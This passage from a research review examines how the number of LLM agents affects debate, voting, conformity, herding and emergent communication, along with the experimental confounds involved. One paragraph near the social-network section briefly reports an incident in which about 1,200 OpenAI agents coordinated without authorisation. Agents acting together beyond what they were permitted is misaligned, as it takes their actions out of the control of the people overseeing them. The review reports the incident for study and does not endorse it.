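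More rounds did not help in the same way. Accuracy fell slightly as rounds increased in both of these studies, although it jumped between the ninth and tenth rounds on StrategyQA. Li and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off or fluctuated, with a slight decline on MATH. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of an extra round doing harm. Three agents correctly agreed that a creditor holding land as security pays the land's management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. In the second round, one agent objected that the article doesn't mention contracts, the other two repeated the objection, and the group changed to the wrong answer.

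Earlier studies disagreed more about group size. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) reports that Du and colleagues found accuracy in mathematics kept rising up to seven agents and levelled off after about four rounds. In other studies, results were best with three or four agents, declined modestly from two agents to four, or dropped significantly from five to ten. Results improved most steadily, up to 40 agents, in a study whose agents voted without debating. These studies used different tasks, models and prompts, and Tillmann points out that many didn't report standard errors, so some of the peaks may be noise.

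An additional agent does not always add an independent answer. In Kaesberg and colleagues' standard set-up, the agents speak in turn, and the later ones often only polish the first agent's draft. When every agent had to write its own draft first, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by an average of 3.3 points. A stricter version, in which agents saw only one another's solutions from the previous turn and could not discuss them, raised it by 7.4 points. Both changes also made the agents' final answers less alike. Varying the number of agents while they speak in turn can therefore understate how much the same number of independent answers would contribute.

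### Splitting a gain into pooling and interaction

To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs to score one agent answering alone, N agents voting without seeing one another's answers, and N agents debating. The gain from pooling is the voting score minus the single-agent score, and the effect of interaction is the debate score minus the voting score.

Choi and colleagues compared single agents, voting and debate on seven sets of questions, with five agents and two rounds of debate. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% alone, 76.9% by voting and 73.8% after debating. Pooling the answers added nearly 5 points and interaction took away 3.1. Comparing only the first and last scores would hide that loss and credit debate with the net gain of 1.7 points.

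Li and colleagues also took a majority vote over five independent answers, so their results allow a similar comparison. The table uses their five-agent debates.

| Questions and model | One agent | Five voting | Five debating | Pooling | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven sets, Qwen2.5-7B (Choi) | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | +4.9 | −3.1 |
| The same without arithmetic | 70.5 | 73.2 | 73.4 | +2.7 | +0.2 |
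| Seven sets, Llama 3.1 8B (Choi) | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | +10.4 | −3.1 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B (Li) | 47.8 | 56.8 | 57.0 | +9.0 | +0.2 |
| MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (Li) | 66.6 | 67.0 | 66.4 | +0.4 | −0.6 |

The average in the second row depends heavily on one task, simple arithmetic, where Qwen agents scored 81% alone, 99% by voting and 76% after debating. Without that task, debate and voting are practically tied. So these experiments are good evidence that most of the gain came from pooling, but weaker evidence that debate usually does harm.

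The last column also reflects more than the influence of other agents. Debaters answer at least twice, and the earlier arithmetic experiment with Qwen2.5-7B showed that a second attempt can change an agent's answer even when it rereads only its own work. Debate also uses more computation than a vote among the same number of agents.

### A model in which debate changes nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with two theorems. The first is the voting result mentioned earlier, which also gives a minimum chance of success for each N. Suppose that there are K possible answers and that the right one is the most likely, ahead of the runner-up by a margin of Δ. If N is greater than K/Δ², the chance that a vote among N independent agents picks the right answer is at least

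1 − exp(−N (Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

This guarantee is loose for small groups. If there are four options and each agent picks the right answer 50% of the time and the runner-up 20% of the time, it gives 100 agents only a 22% chance of success, whereas the true chance is above 99.9%. With five agents and four options, it applies only if the right answer leads the runner-up by at least 89 percentage points. Choi and colleagues prove a separate, tighter result for small groups.

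In the second theorem, which concerns debate, each agent keeps a count for each possible answer and picks an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. Reading an answer adds one to its count. Suppose that five agents each start with three counts for the right answer, A, and two for B, so each picks A 60% of the time. After the opening round, every agent reads all five answers, including its own. On average, three of them are A, which makes the counts six and four, so the agent still picks A 60% of the time. If all five answers were A, it would pick A 80% of the time, and if only one was, 40%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is, its chance of picking A remains exactly 60%.

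A quantity like this is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present one. The theorem requires an agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, which is true at the start for identical agents that all read one another.

In the example, debate makes the final vote slightly less accurate. A vote on the opening answers is right 68.3% of the time, but a new vote after one round of reading is right only 66.7% of the time. Each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but all five have read the same answers, so they are now more likely to make the same mistake. Adding agents helps in this model because it provides more opening answers, which a vote can use without any debate.

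Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of their five agents stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. But the final votes on arithmetic fit the model less well. After five rounds, the Qwen groups scored 67%, compared with 81% for a lone agent, which suggests that debate reduced accuracy on that task.

The model's weak point is its assumption that agents only count answers. An agent that follows majorities more than proportionally, as many did in the experiments on majority force, would not fit it. If A led by 60 to 40, such agents would move toward A, and their individual accuracy would rise when A was right. The group's vote might not change, though, because A was already winning. When Choi and colleagues added a 30% chance that an agent adopts the previous round's majority answer, the two-round debate score rose to 76.3%, just below the 76.9% from voting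 alone.

### When debate can beat a vote

Hu and colleagues (2025) start from different assumptions and reach a different conclusion. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) compare the two theories in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. In Hu and colleagues' theory, every answer reflects a hidden concept, roughly a way of understanding the question. Agents treat the answers they read as evidence about which concept is true.

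The proof that the outcome of a debate is right more often than a vote on the opening answers relies on two main conditions and some milder technical ones. First, once the concept is fixed, an agent's next answer must not depend on anything else in the question or the debate. Second, there must be a correct "seed", an opening answer that fits the true concept better than it fits any false one.

The handshake question shows how one agent could outweigh several. Suppose an agent is undecided about whether to halve the number of handshakes between opponents. It reads three vague wrong answers, each 1.2 times as likely to come from someone with the wrong idea as from someone with the right one. It also reads one clear explanation that each handshake involves two players, and this explanation is five times as likely to come from someone with the right idea. The odds in favour of halving are then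 5/1.2³, or about 2.9 to 1. The agent should therefore be 74% confident in halving, whereas an agent that only counted answers would side with the three wrong ones.

The two theories are compatible, as Yoa and colleagues point out. Debate neither helps nor hurts on average when all the answers carry the same weight, and it helps when right answers are more convincing than wrong ones. But the second theory assumes that agents find right answers more convincing, which isn't guaranteed. One of the theorems, "consistent response amplification", establishes less than its name suggests. It shows that agents do better after reading a correct seed than they would have done without one, but not that they do better than before they read anything.

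Some results do favour debate. In Li and colleagues' main comparison on text questions, three debating agents beat a vote over five independent answers with four of five models, by average margins of 0.5 to 1.3 points. Nguyen and colleagues describe a legal question that Qwen3-8B got wrong in all three attempts because it overlooked an exception in the legal article. In the debate, the first agent noticed the exception and the others agreed, as should happen when a debate starts from a correct answer. With the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, debate to a consensus scored 88.5%, against 80.7% for a vote over three separate answers. That gap probably overstates the effect of interaction, because the debaters also had different expert roles. In addition, the researchers used a temperature of 0.1, at which separate answers hardly vary, so voting could add little, and the vote scored the same as a single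 answer.

In other studies, an agent gave the right answer but the group didn't adopt it. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) ran debates among three agents from different developers on 1,754 questions. After two rounds, the agents were still split two to one on 39% of the questions, and the lone dissenter was right in about a quarter of those. Li and colleagues examined 100 failed debates and attributed 65 of them to agents reinforcing one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, a right answer came up in the debate but didn't become the final answer.

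How well debate works seems to depend heavily on the model running the agents. Zhang and colleagues compared ten-agent debates with voting for nine models on three tasks, and debate did better in only about half of the 27 comparisons. On the order puzzles, debate beat voting by 10 points with Qwen2.5-7B and lost by 13 with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. In the legal experiments, debate with Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.5% or 68.5%, depending on how the agents reached a decision, while separate answers scored 73.1%. A weak model may fail to recognise a good argument. That can't be the whole explanation, because debate also lost by 11 points with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was much better at the puzzles than Qwen2.5-7B when answering alone.

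A larger group is more likely to contain a correct seed, so if debate depends on such seeds, its advantage over voting could grow with N. Under the counting model, that advantage should not grow. Testing this requires scores for both debate and voting at every group size. The closest evidence so far is the earlier experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič, in which the gain from revision was almost the same with one teammate as with twenty-nine. That favours the view that adding agents mainly improves pooling, at least for small models on school mathematics.

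### How many opponents does it take to change an answer?

How agents respond to a majority is easier to measure outside a debate. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged which of several lines matched another in length after actors had all given the same wrong answer. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives error rates of 2.8% with one actor, 12.8% with two and 33.3% with three. Adding more actors made little further difference.

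Many tests of language models use only one majority size, such as the seven unanimous participants in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) varied the majority's size and tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They first asked each model 100 times to fill the gap in a sentence, such as "the ____ destruction of the rainforest", where GPT-6 Luna most often wrote "relentless". Each model then chose from two candidate words and two obviously unsuitable ones, first without seeing other answers and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the candidate it chose less often.

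When a model had often written both words unprompted, one participant made it choose the less popular one 22 percentage points more often on average, and ten raised this to 49 points. Going from five participants to ten changed the average by less than 3 points for every type of word that had an effect. The shift with ten participants varied by model, from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

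The meaning of the suggested word mattered more than the size of the majority. Ten participants moved models by 30 points toward a word the models had never written but that meant nearly the same as their favourite, and by 24 points toward one with a somewhat different meaning. Even ten participants had no effect when the word completely changed the sentence's meaning.

If debating agents respond in the same way, a wrong answer is dangerous when it is plausible, and it already has much of its influence in a group of six, where an agent can face five opponents. Adding five more agents would then add opening answers but little extra influence from a unanimous majority. However, the test differs from a debate in important ways. The other participants were lines of invented text that gave no reasons and never disagreed with each other, and the model answered only once after reading them.

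### When a debate settles on a bias

In a real debate, agents that conform also become part of the majority that others read. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) studied how this feedback affects an initial bias. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built investment portfolios over seven rounds, and Okawa measured how much they invested in the United States. In another task, six agents running on the same model judged whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written the better answer, and could favour their own model's work.

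The outcome depended strongly on how random the agents' choices were. At a temperature of 0.1, the groups settled on the bias in their opening answers within one or two rounds and performed worse. At 0.8 and above, they were much less likely to settle on that bias.

Okawa explains this with a model from the physics of magnets, closely related to the majority-force formula. With two options, the group's average opinion m changes each round according to

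m(next) = tanh[β(Jm + h)]

Here J is how strongly agents conform, h is their own bias, and β falls as their choices become more random. (In the earlier formula, β was the total strength of the response to the majority, which here is βJ.) The threshold is at βJ = 1. Suppose h is 0.05 and J is 1. An agent facing an evenly divided group then picks the favoured option 52% or 53% of the time, depending on β. A very large group that starts evenly split ends with 59% on that option if β = 0.8, and 89% if β = 1.25.

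The threshold is sharp only in an infinitely large group. In a group of six or ten, a few chance choices can delay a biased consensus or bring one about, so the average result changes gradually as conformity or temperature changes. Okawa's controlled experiments showed this gradual change. Mixing different kinds of agents made it more gradual still and made biased consensus less likely. An experimenter who ran the same debate with 6 agents and then with 60 might therefore see a sudden transition only in the larger group, even if individual agents responded to a given majority the same way in both groups.

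Whether adding agents also moves a group across the threshold depends on how their influence combines. If agents respond to the proportion on each side, J stays the same at every size. Okawa's equation for debates instead sums the influence of every agent that a given agent reads. If each contributed equally, conformity would grow with N, and a debate safe with three agents could settle on a bias with ten. The levelling-off between five and ten participants in the word-choice experiment suggests that real influence grows more slowly than that.

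### Who speaks last

Neither theory of debate accounts for the order in which an agent reads the answers, but a prompt has to list them in some order. Zhang and colleagues tested whether order matters with up to 80 answers at once. They sampled 400 answers to each question from Qwen2.5-7B and selected 40 right and 40 wrong ones. In one condition, they started the list with the 40 right answers and gradually added wrong ones after them. In another, the wrong answers came first, and in a third, the two kinds alternated.

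With all 80 answers present, every condition had the same 40 right and 40 wrong answers in a different order, but the results still differed. Agents tended to favour whichever side came later, right or wrong, and adding 20 answers after an opposing block of 40 changed about half of the outcomes. Alternating right and wrong answers gave results between those of the two block orders. The experiment covered only a few questions and a single round of revision based on prepared answers, so it tested how agents read a long list more than how 80 agents would debate.

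The effect also appeared in ordinary debates with ten agents. Putting the right answers last raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on the order puzzles from 41% to 64%. This requires knowing the right answers, so Zhang and colleagues also tried putting the answers with the most agreement last. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, going from three agents to ten then raised accuracy on the puzzles from 74.8% to 85.2%, compared with a rise from 72% to 76% in the usual fixed order. A sweep that adds each new agent at the end of the list changes both group size and position. Shuffling the list for every agent and round would separate the two effects.

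## Do size effects hold outside short games played by fixed models?

In the naming game and the majority-following experiments, agents choose among a few options and their models never change. Researchers have also studied agents that choose from long lists, take part in simulated social networks, or learn as they interact. Adding an agent means something different in each setting.

### Forty-eight songs and seventeen worlds

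In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents recommend songs one after another. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people download songs by unknown bands. A music generator made the 48 songs for the new version, so no model could have learned from its training data which ones were popular. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend, then took no further part.

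For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 separate worlds. In one, 1,440 agents chose songs without knowing what other agents had recommended, which measured each song's appeal to that model. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each, and every agent saw how many recommendations each song had so far. Eight of these worlds listed the songs in random order, and eight listed the most recommended songs first.

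Running many worlds separates the influence of earlier choices from a shared preference. Suppose a song gets 5% of the recommendations in the independent world and 20% in a world with visible counts. A few early agents may have happened to like it, or visible counts may always magnify this model's tastes in the same way. The second explanation is more likely if the song gets about 20% in all eight worlds. If it gets 60% in one world and almost nothing in the others, the early choices must have caused the difference, because the model, songs and instructions were the same each time.

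Chance alone makes worlds differ a little. To measure how much, Hashemi and colleagues randomly split the independent agents into two groups of 720 and compared each song's share in the two groups, repeating this 1,000 times. The average difference was 0.28 percentage points. The average difference between worlds that listed popular songs first was 2.4 points, more than the average song's share of 2.1% (100/48). Two worlds with no recommended songs in common would differ by 4.2 points.

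The first 30 agents strongly influenced later ones. With Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, their recommendations had a correlation of 0.998 with those of all later agents in the same world when popular songs came first. Songs' shares in these worlds had a correlation of only 0.118 with their shares in the independent world. With GPT-5, the two correlations were much closer, at 0.889 and 0.815.

More capable models generally strayed less from their independent choices, and reasoning models varied less between worlds than other models. Newer models have since overtaken Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the experiment, so herding on a task this simple may be weaker today.

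### What a longer sequence does

Hashemi and colleagues never varied the size of their influence worlds. Each agent in these worlds acts only once, so the number of agents is also the number of turns. Because agents aren't told how many others will follow, the first 100 turns of a 720-agent world are equivalent to a complete world of 100. Each world's turn-by-turn record can therefore serve as a rough test of the effect of size, although the results at different sizes are not independent.

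The differences between worlds generally levelled off or shrank as the worlds grew. Some shrinkage would occur even if agents didn't influence each other, because chance differences fall as 1/√N. Two groups of 30 independent agents would differ by about 1.4 points per song, compared with 0.28 for two groups of 720.

A longer sequence also gives a group time to correct an early mistake. To test for this, the researchers split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the independent ranking. In the human data from Music Lab, the later half was closer to that ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. In the LLM worlds, the change varied in direction, and it averaged close to zero when popular songs came first. (The comparison with people is loose, since they listened to different songs and downloaded them instead of recommending them.)

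Whether 720 agents are enough to reveal a correction depends on how strongly agents follow the counts. In a simple model, a fraction a of agents ignores the counts and chooses by appeal, while the rest pick each song with probability equal to its current share of recommendations. After n recommendations, the expected gap between a song's share and its independent share is proportional to n⁻ᵃ.

| Agents that ignore the counts | Part of the gap that ten times as many agents remove | Agents needed to halve the gap |
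|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 4 times as many |
| 10% | 21% | 1,024 times as many |

If only a tenth of agents judge for themselves, the group corrects itself, but so slowly that a test with 720 agents could easily miss the correction. If agents follow the leading song more than proportionally, as agents do with majorities in some other experiments, the group may never correct itself. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out correction in longer sequences.

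Early luck matters more in this setting than in the naming game. In larger naming-game groups, chance differences among the first choices tend to average out. In a sequence, 30 agents always make the first 30 choices, however many agents come later. The counts also never expire, whereas a naming-game agent soon loses its oldest rounds from memory. Adding agents can therefore make the naming game's outcome predictable while the sequence's outcome still depends on its first few choices.

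### Simulated social networks

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *OASIS*, a simulator of the social networks X and Reddit that can hold a million agents. A recommendation program chooses which posts each agent reads, and the agent may then post, comment, like or follow. Two of their experiments, both using Meta's Llama 3 8B, varied the number of agents.

In the first, agents discussed whether a successful novelist called Helen should risk her time on a more ambitious book. The researchers questioned the same 196 agents in networks of 196, 10,196 and 100,196. GPT-4o-mini rated their advice more helpful in the larger networks. The researchers also found it more diverse, from a visual map of the answers.

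Questioning the same 196 agents at every network size was a good choice, because it kept the larger networks from simply supplying more answers to judge. But those agents had profiles based on real X users with many followers, while a language model had invented the profiles of all the others. The smallest network therefore had no invented users, but they made up 98% of the middle one and 99.8% of the largest. The experiment also had no control in which the agents didn't interact. The 196 agents' advice might have improved just as much if they had read a fixed selection of posts by invented users and received no replies.

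The second experiment used posts that made false statements, such as that Shanghai is a twin city of Atlanta. Each post started with one like, one dislike or neither, and GPT-4o rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the comments disagreed with it. The starting vote made no visible difference with 100 agents, but with 10,000, posts that started with a dislike drew more disagreement than the others, and disagreement was higher overall. Yang and colleagues conclude that herding became more pronounced as the number of agents grew.

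The network of 100 agents may have been too small to reveal the effect. It produced about 14 new comments per time step, or roughly five for each kind of post, while the largest network, with 10,000 agents, produced 1,393. If the comments vary equally in both, averages from the larger network are about ten times as precise, so an effect of the same strength could be clear there but undetectable in the smaller one.

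The number of posts also grew with the number of agents, from 219 to 21,919. At each step, about a tenth of the agents were active and each read five recommended posts, so a recommended post had about one reader on average at every population size. This kept the conversations from becoming more crowded, but the average post did not gain a larger audience. If the effect did grow, it's unclear how the extra agents caused it. Yang and colleagues' control posts had no starting vote, but agents could still read and answer one another's comments on them, so the experiment had no control without interaction.

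The simulation with a million agents compared how four true and four false news stories spread. More of the agents' posts resembled the false stories, but the researchers ran this experiment at only one size. The number of agents also doesn't show how many took part. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that OASIS agents are not all active all the time and that some of their actions don't involve a language model. Ordinary users had a 1% chance of being active over 60 time steps. If that chance applied to each step, as it did in the Reddit experiments, about 55% of them never did anything.

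Large groups of agents have also coordinated outside planned experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluator METR, examined OpenAI agents that coordinated without authorisation in July 2026. Greenblatt's (2026) summary puts their number at about 1,200. With no smaller group for comparison, this case cannot show whether the number of agents mattered.

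### When agents learn from one another

In research on learned communication, agents are small neural networks that start without a language and, unlike LLM agents, adjust their weights as they play. Training with a different N therefore produces different agents. An agent trained with a hundred partners has to cope with many partners' habits instead of relying on those of one.

*Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) found little or no consistent benefit from larger populations of neural networks, although studies of people had suggested that larger communities develop more regular languages. Speakers described an image in a short sequence of symbols, and listeners had to pick it out from as many as 1,024 candidates. Each agent trained equally often, on average, at every population size.

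Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication*, found a similar result when all agents learned at the same speed. But when they gave each agent a random learning speed, going from 2 speakers and 2 listeners to 20 of each made the speakers' languages more alike. It also raised compositionality, the tendency to describe similar objects with similar messages, by an average of 22%.

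Part of this effect may come from the random choice of learning speeds. Rita and colleagues found that languages were better when speakers learned faster than listeners, and they suggest that a few very slow listeners can force speakers to use a more structured language. A larger population is more likely to contain such a listener. The large mixed populations did no better than the best small ones, whose learning speeds the researchers had set deliberately. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review of this research, describes the effect of group size as only partly reproduced. *Revisiting Populations in Multiagent Communication* (2023) mentions several negative results from training agents in populations.

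In these studies, some agents always spoke and others always listened. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* tested the effect of fixing roles by training ten agents on photographs of celebrities until they succeeded in 95% of games. When agents took both roles, two of them chose the same symbol for the same scene 74% of the time. When roles were fixed, two speakers did so only 16% of the time, because listeners had learned each speaker's private language. A study that varied population size but recorded only success could therefore fail to show whether the group had a convention.

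### How much training is the same amount?

Researchers comparing populations of learning agents must decide what to hold constant. If each agent in a population of N plays K games with random partners, it plays an average of K/(N − 1) games with each partner. Keeping K fixed therefore gives agents in larger populations less practice with each partner. Keeping the number of games per pair fixed makes K grow with N, so agents in larger populations get more training overall. Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, warns that fixing K can leave large groups undertrained, while fixing the games per pair can overtrain them.

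The 2026 study of cultural evolution used the first option, with everyday photographs and agents that took both roles. The table adds the average number of games per pair, calculated from the 100,000 games each agent played.

| Agents | Games per agent | Games per pair | Success | Same symbol for the same scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | about 11,100 | 99.0% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 100,000 | about 1,010 | 97.4% | 91.6% |
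| 1,000 | 100,000 | about 100 | 95.9% | 92.0% |

Agreement on symbols hardly changed, even though each pair in the largest population had about a hundredth of the practice. Success fell by three points, which the researchers attribute to knowledge taking longer to spread among more agents. Longer training might therefore eliminate this drop.

How often agents change partners also affects the results. In another test with 100 agents, pairs played 10, 100 or 500 games together before updating their weights. Success and agreement were both lower when pairs stayed together longer.

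Kim used a third rule, training every group to the same level of mutual understanding. Agents communicated about handwritten digits by drawing lines, and training stopped when 95% of games within the group succeeded. The total training needed grew roughly in proportion to group size N, although the number of possible pairs grows with the square of N. If each agent had needed to learn every partner's habits separately, the total should have grown faster.

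### Training at one size and testing at another

Kim then paired agents from different groups, having trained 16 groups separately at each size. One agent drew and the other chose from ten images, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Agents that had trained only with themselves succeeded 22.9% of the time, and agents from groups of 256 succeeded 89.8% of the time. Every test involved two agents, so the increase must come from how training at different sizes had changed them.

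Agents from larger groups drew lines that looked more like the target images, which helps to explain the result, because resemblance gives strangers something in common. Arbitrary symbols don't resemble what they stand for, so two large groups could each develop an excellent language that the other couldn't understand. Communication with strangers improved much more slowly when only one side varied, with many senders training with a single receiver or many receivers with a single sender.

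A fully crossed design would vary both sizes, training agents in groups of several sizes, freezing their weights, and then testing them in groups of several sizes. Here is an invented example, in which the percentages are success rates:

| | Tested in pairs | Tested in groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in pairs | 60% | 45% |
| Trained in groups of 32 | 90% | 85% |

An ordinary sweep trains and tests at the same size, so it would compare 60% with 85% and report a gain of 25 points. The full table shows that training in the larger group adds 30 or 40 points, depending on the test size, while testing in the larger group subtracts 15 or 5, depending on the training size. Naming-game sweeps with LLM agents fill in only one row of the table, because the models' training is fixed and only the group size at test varies. Kim's experiment fills in only one column, because it varies the group size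 in training and keeps the test size fixed.

Group size at test can affect the agents' behaviour only if they can still influence one another. Chaabouni and colleagues could test fewer agents than they had trained by taking the first few speakers and listeners and averaging over all possible pairs. If the agents have frozen weights and no memory of earlier games, adding more of them to such a test only makes the average steadier. Chaabouni and colleagues also let several listeners vote on an image, which can improve accuracy, but only by pooling their separate answers. A test for interaction would need agents that have a record of recent games, as LLM agents do.

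The experimenter also has to decide which agents to test together. Two agents from a trained group of 32 have already adapted to each other, but in a test group of 32 assembled from 16 trained pairs, each agent has trained with only one of the others. Comparing these two test groups would confound group size with familiarity. Drawing every member of a test group from a different training group avoids this, but testing 32 such agents that each trained in a group of 32 would require training 1,024 agents.

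## What else changes when agents are added, and how can an experiment allow for it?

Raising the number of agents nearly always changes something else. Going from 24 agents to 200 may also change how often each agent plays, how soon it meets the same partner again, how much text the models process and how many runs the budget allows. Any of these changes can produce a curve that looks like an effect of group size. Researchers can correct for most of them, though some corrections change something else.

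### How often each agent plays

Suppose every run of a naming game stops after 1,000 pairings. Each pairing involves two agents, so an agent plays about 83 times in a group of 24 but only 10 times in a group of 200. In a group of 1,000, it plays twice on average, and about 14% of the agents never play at all. Large groups would seem bad at forming conventions simply because their members had played so few times.

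The usual remedy is to measure time per agent. Flint and colleagues count time in rounds of N pairings. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), a preprint of the majority-following study, advances time by 1/N whenever an agent chooses, so each agent chooses once per unit of time on average.

Random pairing still gives some agents fewer games than others. After an average of ten games each, about 3% of the agents in a group of 200 have played fewer than five, so their five-round memories aren't full yet. Shuffling the whole group and pairing everyone off once per round avoids this.

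### Meeting the same partner again

In a group of 6, an agent has five possible partners. If a program picks partners at random, the chance that an agent's five meetings are all with different partners is 4/5 × 3/5 × 2/5 × 1/5, or about 4%, so the chance of meeting some partner more than once is about 96%. That chance falls to 37% with 24 agents and 5% with 200.

Agents in a small group meet the same partners more often, so they are partly responding to their own earlier influence. If agent 1 says Q to agent 2 and the two soon meet again, agent 2's next word partly reflects what agent 1 said. Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that random pairing in a group of 24 makes repeat meetings rare enough to prevent pockets of entrenched behaviour from forming. They tried 200 agents partly to see whether the agents would still agree when repeat meetings were even rarer.

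To separate the effect of repeated meetings from that of group size, an experimenter could let each agent in a group of 200 meet only the same five others, as in a group of 6. If the result resembles that of the small groups, repetition is probably the cause. The test is imperfect because fixed partners turn the group into a network that a word may need many steps to cross. The experimenter could instead forbid partners from meeting again within five rounds, which works in large groups but is impossible in a pair.

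### Computation per agent and in total

More agents usually means more model calls. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many independent answers from a single agent would use as many tokens as one debate. For K agents and T rounds, in which each agent reads the others' latest answers, the number is

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

Here r is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes, and the rest are the prompt. If r is one half and the debate lasts two rounds, two agents use as many tokens as 5 independent answers, five agents as many as 20, and ten agents as many as 65. Going from two agents to ten therefore multiplies the tokens by 13.

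This extra computation can account for much of what looks like teamwork. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat one answer from a single agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared once the single agent could also give several answers.

A researcher can cap either the calls each agent makes or the calls the whole group makes. The table uses invented numbers to show what each cap does.

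| Agents | Total calls if each agent gets 12 | Calls per agent if the group gets 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 48 |
| 4 | 48 | 12 |
| 24 | 288 | 2 |

The cap per agent gives every agent the same allowance at every group size, so larger groups can use more in total. *AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used this cap for teams that search the web for the answer to a question and share notes through a common store. With one to eight copies of the same model, team accuracy rose with team size under every rule tested for choosing a final answer. That rise alone doesn't show that sharing helped, because eight agents had eight times the allowance of one. But the average accuracy of individual agents also rose before levelling off at about five agents. Combining the agents' answers can't raise that average, so its rise is better evidence that the shared notes helped.

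A total cap fixes the budget for the whole group, so each agent does less as more are added. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses this cap in a theory of when a fixed budget is better spent on many agents than on strengthening one. The cap is a poor choice for the naming game because 24 agents with two calls each could not fill a five-round memory, so their failure to agree would be weak evidence about the effect of group size.

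Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, all running on the same small model. They used an automated search to improve the prompts for each. When both searches had the same total number of calls, the team later completed 76.9% of a set of simulated household tasks and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The team also made 1.8 times as many calls per task in the final test. When the searches instead had the same number of attempts, which gave the team two to three times as many calls, both scored 73.9%.

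Studies that equalise computation still disagree, partly because they equalise different measures of it. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) counts only the tokens spent on intermediate reasoning, leaving out prompts and final answers, and finds that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that take several steps to answer. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) matches overall compute budgets and favours a design in which one model combines the answers of several others. Extra computation helped most on hard tasks, where 15 to 20 times the budget of a single chain of reasoning added 9 percentage points.

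The group and the control often don't need to use exactly equal resources. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that a group shows a gain from communication over a particular control only if that control used at least as many resources as the group. A control that used no more resources than the group and did at least as well is enough to rule out a gain.

### Runs that end too early

A time limit that suits small groups may be too short for large ones. When De Marzo and colleagues stopped their comparison of models, groups of 50 Llama 3 70B agents were clearly moving toward agreement, but many had not reached it. If an experiment counts only failures, these groups look the same as groups above their critical size, which would not agree within any practical time limit.

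A time limit can also make the strong word seem to win more often than it would, because runs that end on the weak word tend to take longer in large naming-game groups. Suppose that 80 of 100 runs would eventually end on the strong word and 20 on the weak one, but the limit cuts off 8 of the strong-word runs and 10 of the weak-word runs. Of the 82 runs that finish, 72 end on the strong word, so its share appears to be 88% instead of 80%. Flint and colleagues' limit of 1,000 rounds was long enough to avoid most of this distortion.

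An experiment can allow for this by showing the share of runs in agreement over time at each group size and reporting unfinished runs as unfinished. Running a few of the largest groups for ten times as long also helps show whether that share is still rising or has levelled off.

### Fewer runs, and a different method, at large sizes

Large groups are expensive, so researchers tend to run fewer of them. When De Marzo and colleagues measured how long GPT-4 Turbo groups took to agree, they averaged over five groups at most sizes, but ran only three groups of 500 and one of 1,000. Because each agent reads everyone else's opinion, a group of 1,000 reads about 400 times as many opinions per round as a group of 50. To save money, they also left Claude 3 Opus out of the size sweep and stopped adding agents once a model's majority force was clearly below 1. They would therefore have missed any recovery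 in that force at larger sizes.

A run produces only one group outcome, even with a thousand agents, so adding agents does not make up for having too few runs. If all five runs at some size end in agreement, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as 55%, using a 95% confidence bound. That bound drops to 37% if there are only three runs, and to 5% if there is only one.

Running large groups fewer times than small ones can create an apparent trend. Suppose groups of every size choose fairly between two words, and a researcher labels the more frequent winner at each size the "strong" word after seeing the results. On average, the strong word will have won about 56% of the time with 40 runs and about 69% with five. Large groups with fewer runs will therefore seem more biased, even though they choose just as fairly. Choosing which word to call strong before the experiment removes this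 problem. It is also better to run every size equally often than to test more sizes with fewer runs each.

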